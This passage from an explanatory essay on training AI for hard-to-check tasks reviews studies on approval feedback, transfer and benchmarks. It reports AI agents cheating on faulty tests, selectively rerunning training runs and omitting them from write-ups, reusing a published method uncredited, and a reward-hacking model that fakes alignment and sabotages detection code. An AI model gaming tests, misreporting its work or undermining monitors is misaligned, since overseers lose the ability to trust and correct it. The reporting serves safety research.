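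Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating much more if they came before a teammate's cheat was accepted. After a warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the teammate's cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted. An operator who discovers a wrong approval should therefore probably remove the work from the shared record rather than just relabel it.

The habit also carried over to new problems, though only within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%.

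These results don't apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the study can't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

### What specific complaints add

The case against approval as a reward is weaker when people explain what is wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much such complaints help a model revise its answers.

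They had a model damage good answers to difficult questions, for example by swapping cause and effect or removing an essential detail. Such a detail might be the condition that limits a database command to deleting inactive accounts. Without it, the command would delete every account. The same model wrote complaints about the damage. That model and a smaller one then each tried to improve the damaged answers, once with a complaint and once without. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison with complaints from real conversations.

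| Share of problems fixed | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| **Damaged answers, larger model** | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| **Damaged answers, smaller model** | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| **Real conversations, larger model** | 70% | 89% |
| **Real conversations, smaller model** | 26% | 53% |

Complaints helped in every case. Before testing the real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed those that reflected only one person's wishes. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. That user has the final say on what they want to eat, but their complaint doesn't show that the next person who asks for pasta wants a vegan recipe. A model classed only 47.9% of the real complaints as useful for everyone.

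The researchers also found a reason earlier work had seen little value in complaints. They took cases from real conversations in which only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a strong model to judge which revision was better. It chose the fixed answer in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A developer who relied on that judge could easily conclude that complaints make answers worse.

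The results for real conversations are less certain than those for damaged answers. A model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its judgments agreed well with human labels on the damaged answers (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real conversations (0.24). The damaged answers also had a known fault, whereas in a real conversation "fixed" means only that the revision did what the user asked, and the user may have been mistaken. The study tested revisions of single answers, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain from training on complaints.

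### Asking again once the outcome is known

Another option is to keep human feedback but collect it later. An operator who approves the full-disk repair within a minute sees that the website is working, but would judge the repair very differently 20 days later, when the disk is full again. Expert reviewers likewise lowered their scores for AI research ideas after people had tried them out.

Waiting is often too slow for training. *RLHS* (2025) proposes *hindsight simulation* to reduce the problem in RLHF. The general idea is to show an evaluator a plausible later outcome before asking for a verdict. For the disk repair, a developer could copy the server, run 20 days' worth of logging in a few minutes, and ask the operator which repair they prefer.

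This works only as well as the simulation. A copy of a server behaves much like the original, so the operator would see the disk fill up. A simulation of the Lisbon bakery's next three years would have to assume how many people will buy bread there, which is the main thing the directors don't know. If the simulation relied on the same assumptions as the plan, its results would make the plan look good whether or not it was.

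Real outcomes can also mislead, since the bakery might make money only because a rival closed. Later feedback is still better than immediate feedback when the main problem is a hidden fault, as with the disk, but it helps much less when the problem is luck.

### Help for the person who approves

Operators may also approve fewer mistakes if they have help. Wen and colleagues list several kinds of help that other researchers have tried, such as having a model write tests or criticise the work, or having two models debate the answer. They point out that most of this research didn't test whether the help works on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones that remain after training.

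An AI reviewer can work very well when it knows what to look for. Vaid's reviewer did, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. A reviewer is less reliable on problems it couldn't solve itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had their larger model judge pairs of the smaller model's revisions in which only one revision fixed the damage. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it had repaired the answer without help, but 72.2% on questions where it had needed the complaint. An operator's assistant is therefore most likely to miss the faults that the model that did the work also missed, especially if both are the same model.

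Wen and colleagues trained a detector to identify their model's wrong programs from its internal activity, but it did little better than chance. The same method had been almost perfect at detecting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage programs. One possible reason is that training had merely favoured the kinds of mistakes that people miss, so nothing inside Wen and colleagues' model marked its wrong programs as deceptive.

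### Recording what the operator checked

An easier improvement is to store more than the click. For the invoice function, "approved" alone doesn't show what the operator checked, but "approved after trying 14/07/2025" shows that they tested one date, and that a month-first function would have passed the same test. A useful record would include which of the four meanings the operator intended, what they looked at and what they ran. A developer could then treat a merge without any tests as acceptance and give it little weight as evidence that the code is correct.

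Much of this takes no extra effort from the operator, because the software already records which files they opened and which tests they ran. But it can't record how carefully they read. The students in Wen and colleagues' study ran several tests on some wrong programs and still approved them, so even a detailed record of checking doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

A developer can estimate how accurate an operator's verdicts are by auditing a random sample. Suppose an operator approves 800 of 1,000 results, and the audit suggests that 90% of the approved results and 30% of the rejected ones are correct. Then about 780 results are correct, of which the operator approved 720, or 92%. The other 220 or so are wrong, and the operator approved 80 of them, or 36%. J, the difference between these two approval rates, is about 0.56, so the approvals are quite informative even though more than a third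 of the wrong results were approved.

The sample has to include rejected results, because the 90% figure alone could mean either that the operator is a good judge or that the model is usually right anyway. The developer also has to repeat the audit after each round of training. By the rough estimate above, an audit of the students' verdicts before Wen and colleagues trained their coding model would have given a J of 0.36, which would have been too high after the training.

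## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

Developers who can't get a trustworthy reward for business plans could train a model on programs and proofs instead, and hope that its plans improve too. Researchers call this carryover *transfer*. Programmers learn some habits that are useful elsewhere, such as noticing that two assumptions contradict each other or dropping an approach that isn't working. If a model picks up those habits from code, the lack of a checker for plans matters much less.

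Dwarkesh Patel describes transfer as the AI companies' big research bet. They expect a model that practises millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated environments to become a general problem solver that can make progress on an open-ended task for weeks.

### Who expects it to work

The writer Benjamin Todd argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026) that AI is only a couple of years behind on harder-to-check tasks. He says checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work when feedback is slow or noisy, but they take longer. He also argues that skills carry over from tasks that are easier to check. Todd thinks four more years of current trends would probably produce superhuman AI at many of the harder-to-check tasks, though research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

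The philosopher Toby Ord, responding to an Anthropic essay in June 2026, suspected that transfer is weaker and that skill at hard-to-check tasks will level off lower. Present data can't easily settle this disagreement, because a skill that lags by two years can follow the same curve as one that will level off early, until the second one flattens.

Patel worries that an agent that has practised short tasks may not know how to run a business for years. Patel cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones, but admits to perhaps reading too much into it. The remark concerns how much text a model can handle, so it is weak evidence about planning. Patel still expects practice on checkable tasks to make agents competent enough to start real work and learn the rest there.

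Todd's main evidence is that AI is improving nearly everywhere. On Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. About 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and these bring in about 10% of revenue. If both figures cover the same set of books, the AI-heavy ones earn on average about 44% as much as the others. People are buying these books, but sales don't show that the writing is good.

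None of this evidence separates transfer from direct practice. Companies also train models on hard-to-check tasks, using rubrics and preferences, so a model's legal work could improve even if its coding practice contributed nothing. Todd's forecast counts both routes, so it doesn't depend on which matters more, but the difference matters to a company deciding whether more coding practice will improve the plans its model writes.

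### Judging philosophical arguments

Philosophy is a good place to look for transfer, because nobody has an answer key for questions such as whether people have free will. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, built a benchmark called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) on the idea that people can often agree about the quality of an argument even when they disagree about its conclusion. It contains 560 texts defending positions and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated the arguments, and the model being tested rates them too. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100.

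One of the texts contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from two plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first fact already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this objection between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, since a report of what somebody believes isn't itself a moral claim. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The experts rated a different objection between 0.95 and 1, that calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs as well.

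Models have improved a lot since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two smaller benchmarks into a single score. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Because experts disagree with each other, the researchers put the realistic ceiling at about 91 out of 100. Scores have risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. The researchers loosely expect LMCA scores to start approaching their ceiling around August 2027. On Todd's trend line, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028.

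This is evidence against an early plateau, at least in judging arguments. But a model could raise its score by recognising who wrote an argument. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) warn in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that the model-written arguments in their collection are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examined this using an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B. Before any extra training, the model rated 29% of very weak arguments by other models 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of equally weak arguments by people, so its bias towards fluent machine prose lowered its score. After training on a few hundred expert ratings, it rated no very weak argument that highly. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the arguments, which suggests that the model had learned more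 than a style.

A longer training run on only 262 rated arguments cut the model's error on new ones from 0.1106 to 0.0532. That supports Todd's claim that ordinary training works on hard-to-check tasks, and the run needed no transfer from mathematics or code beyond whatever the model already had. But it only trained the model to judge arguments, not to produce them. The researchers next want to use such judges as reward models, and they expect a policy trained this way to find many ways to exploit them.

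### The missing experiment

To test transfer directly, researchers would train one of two copies of a model on mathematics and code. Readers would then compare stories or advice from the two copies without knowing which copy wrote which. Existing studies only approximate this design.

The Tülu 3 team trained mostly on mathematics, and scores on two coding tests barely changed, but this only tests transfer from one checkable subject to another. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained only on checkable problems and wrote poorly. Its training also skipped the usual stage of imitating good answers, which alone could explain the poor writing.

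In *SARL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small model on competition mathematics and another on open-ended prompts, rewarding both for well-organised reasoning instead of right answers. They tested the second copy on a mixed set of tasks but the mathematics copy only on mathematics, although testing it on the mixed set too would have been a useful test of transfer. The copy trained on open-ended prompts gained 6 points on creative tasks and 15 on coding, but its training prompts included coding, and automated judges gave the scores.

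Reasoning models learn to write out long chains of thought mainly by practising mathematics and code. If that skill were general, it should help them judge philosophical arguments. Cooper and colleagues in the Redwood group tested this more directly by comparing ten pairs of models, mostly from 2025, with one model in each pair reasoning first and the other answering directly. Reasoning reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. On average, it reduced the error by 0.001, where random guessing has an error of 0.173 and the best model had an error of 0.080. The researchers' best guess was that training on easily checked subjects doesn't generalise to conceptual questions.

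Their comparison is weaker than it looks, because six of the pairs used the same model twice with a setting changed. The version that answered directly had the same training as the other, so those pairs show only whether writing out its reasoning helps a model while it is judging.

Two models from the French company Mistral allow a better comparison. Mistral made Magistral Medium by training Mistral Medium with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and the error fell from 0.145 to 0.141. For the company's smaller models, it fell from 0.165 to 0.150. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.02, so the data are consistent with either no transfer or a modest amount.

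Newer models may differ. In a small test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.8's error by nearly a quarter, from 0.0651 to 0.0501. The researchers used different methods to get the ratings with and without reasoning, which could account for some of the gap. The result also can't show whether the reasoning was useful because of practice at mathematics and code or because of some other training.

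### Research taste

Companies that want AI to do their research also need it to have *research taste*, the ability to choose problems and experiments well. *TastyBench* treats this ability as a multiplier on computing power, since a researcher who picks better experiments learns more from each one.

Todd cites a benchmark called TastEval that measures taste in this way. The model designs experiments to find the best way to reach a set goal, such as adapting another model to a particular task. A model that designs efficient experiments reaches the same performance with less computing power. According to Todd, scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026.

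Models did much worse on a benchmark with a similar name, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which they predicted which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and almost all the models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5, which led the index of conceptual reasoning that month, scored near chance.

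The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points. Fable 5 also scored 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *TASTE* estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

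### Scoring what has no answer key

Before the experts discussed the proposals with each other, they agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Talking in pairs and keeping only strong preferences raised agreement to 68%. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised it to the reported 77%. Baig and colleagues had good reason to filter, because a benchmark with nearly random labels can't measure anything. But filtering removes the close calls, which probably take up much of a research director's day.

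Every benchmark for a hard-to-check task has some version of this problem. Its designers need to score the answers, so they end up measuring the part of the task that people can score.

| Benchmark | What the model does | What decides the score | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LMCA** | Rates arguments against a position | Agreement with experts' ratings | Thinking of a good argument in the first place |
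| **ACCoRD** | States probabilities and preferences on conceptual questions | Whether the answers are logically consistent | Whether they are right |
| **DTBench** | Answers multiple-choice questions about decision theory | An answer key | Questions on which experts differ |
| **TastEval** | Designs experiments towards a set goal | Performance for the computing used | Whether the goal was worth pursuing |
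| **TASTE** | Chooses between research proposals | Experts' confident preferences | Close calls |

ACCoRD and DTBench are the two smaller parts of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. ACCoRD tests whether a model's probability estimates are consistent. For example, one copy of a model might estimate the probability of A and another copy the probability of both A and B, and the second estimate must not be higher. A model with absurd but consistent beliefs would get a perfect score. DTBench contains questions with definite answers about situations such as dealing with a near-copy of oneself. It is the part of the index where models are closest to a perfect score, with Fable 5 answering 98% of questions correctly. Models are further from a perfect score on the parts without an answer key, as both Todd and Ord would expect.

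For the bakery chain, a test like TastEval would show how efficiently a model can find the best street in Lisbon, but not whether the chain should have expanded there at all. Rising scores on these benchmarks are real progress, and in some cases they probably cover most of what a user needs. But they are weaker evidence of how well a model handles the choices that the designers had to remove to make scoring possible.

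A smaller limitation is that LMCA uses correlation, which doesn't measure whether a model is too harsh or too generous overall. A model that rated every argument exactly half as high as the experts did would still score 100. The omission matters if a developer wants to use the model as a judge with a pass mark.

### Faster progress on well-specified tasks

If hard-to-check skills do lag, the size of the gap depends on how fast the checkable ones are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that rate. After eleven weeks at the company, the evaluators concluded that its models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

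Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

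Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to more complex work. This matters a lot for the transfer dispute. If all skills sped up equally, a gap of two years at the old pace would take about one year to cross. If only checkable skills sped up, the gap would grow each year by about 0.9 years of old-pace progress. Todd notes that TastEval scores accelerated at about the same time, which hints that the speed-up reaches some research skills too, though TastEval also gives the model a number to improve.

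### A whole research project

Epoch AI tested the combined skill with InnovationEval, which asks an agent to invent a better way to train a model, try it out, analyse the results and repeat. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the agents' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Human researchers had recently published the method, but the tested models had never seen it. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours on specialised training chips and no internet access.

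Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Most of that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement.

Every attempt produced a score, so checkability can't be the whole explanation. But attempts were slow and expensive, so the agents had to choose which ideas to try, which fits Patel's worry about long tasks. Execution was also a problem, since newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra did best of these by partly rebuilding the published method, without mentioning where the idea came from.

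The study covers one paper in one field. Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than models would have done a year earlier, so a higher score next year would not be surprising.

Both agents also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and reporting the good ones. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will beat the average by about 1.5 points even though nothing has improved. The agents' written reasoning showed they knew this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

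### Bad habits and good ones

Fishing for a lucky run looks a lot like cheating on a coding test. The study doesn't show where the agents learned it, but an experiment at Anthropic shows that cheating in one setting can spread to others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's training where those cheats worked. One cheat made the program stop early with exit code 0, so the tests appeared to have passed.

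The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that were never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF with chat-style prompts then made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

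One remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. It kept cheating, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. A likely explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating teaches it to break rules more generally only when the cheating is forbidden. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did more varied safety training. Because the researchers supplied the cheats and chose tasks where those cheats would work, the experiment can't show how often cheating leads to wider misbehaviour in normal training.

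Good behaviour can also carry over to new tasks. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas, even though advising someone else is a different task from acting. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

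Training directly on cases like those in the test also raised the test score, but it didn't improve the results of separate audits. The examples most like the test carried over worst, perhaps because a model can learn the right response to a familiar case without learning the reason for it. Similarly, a model could pass a coding test by recognising the type of test, without gaining the understanding of the problem that might help it with a business plan. But both studies measured conduct rather than skill, so neither shows that practice at coding makes a model better at writing a story or choosing a city.
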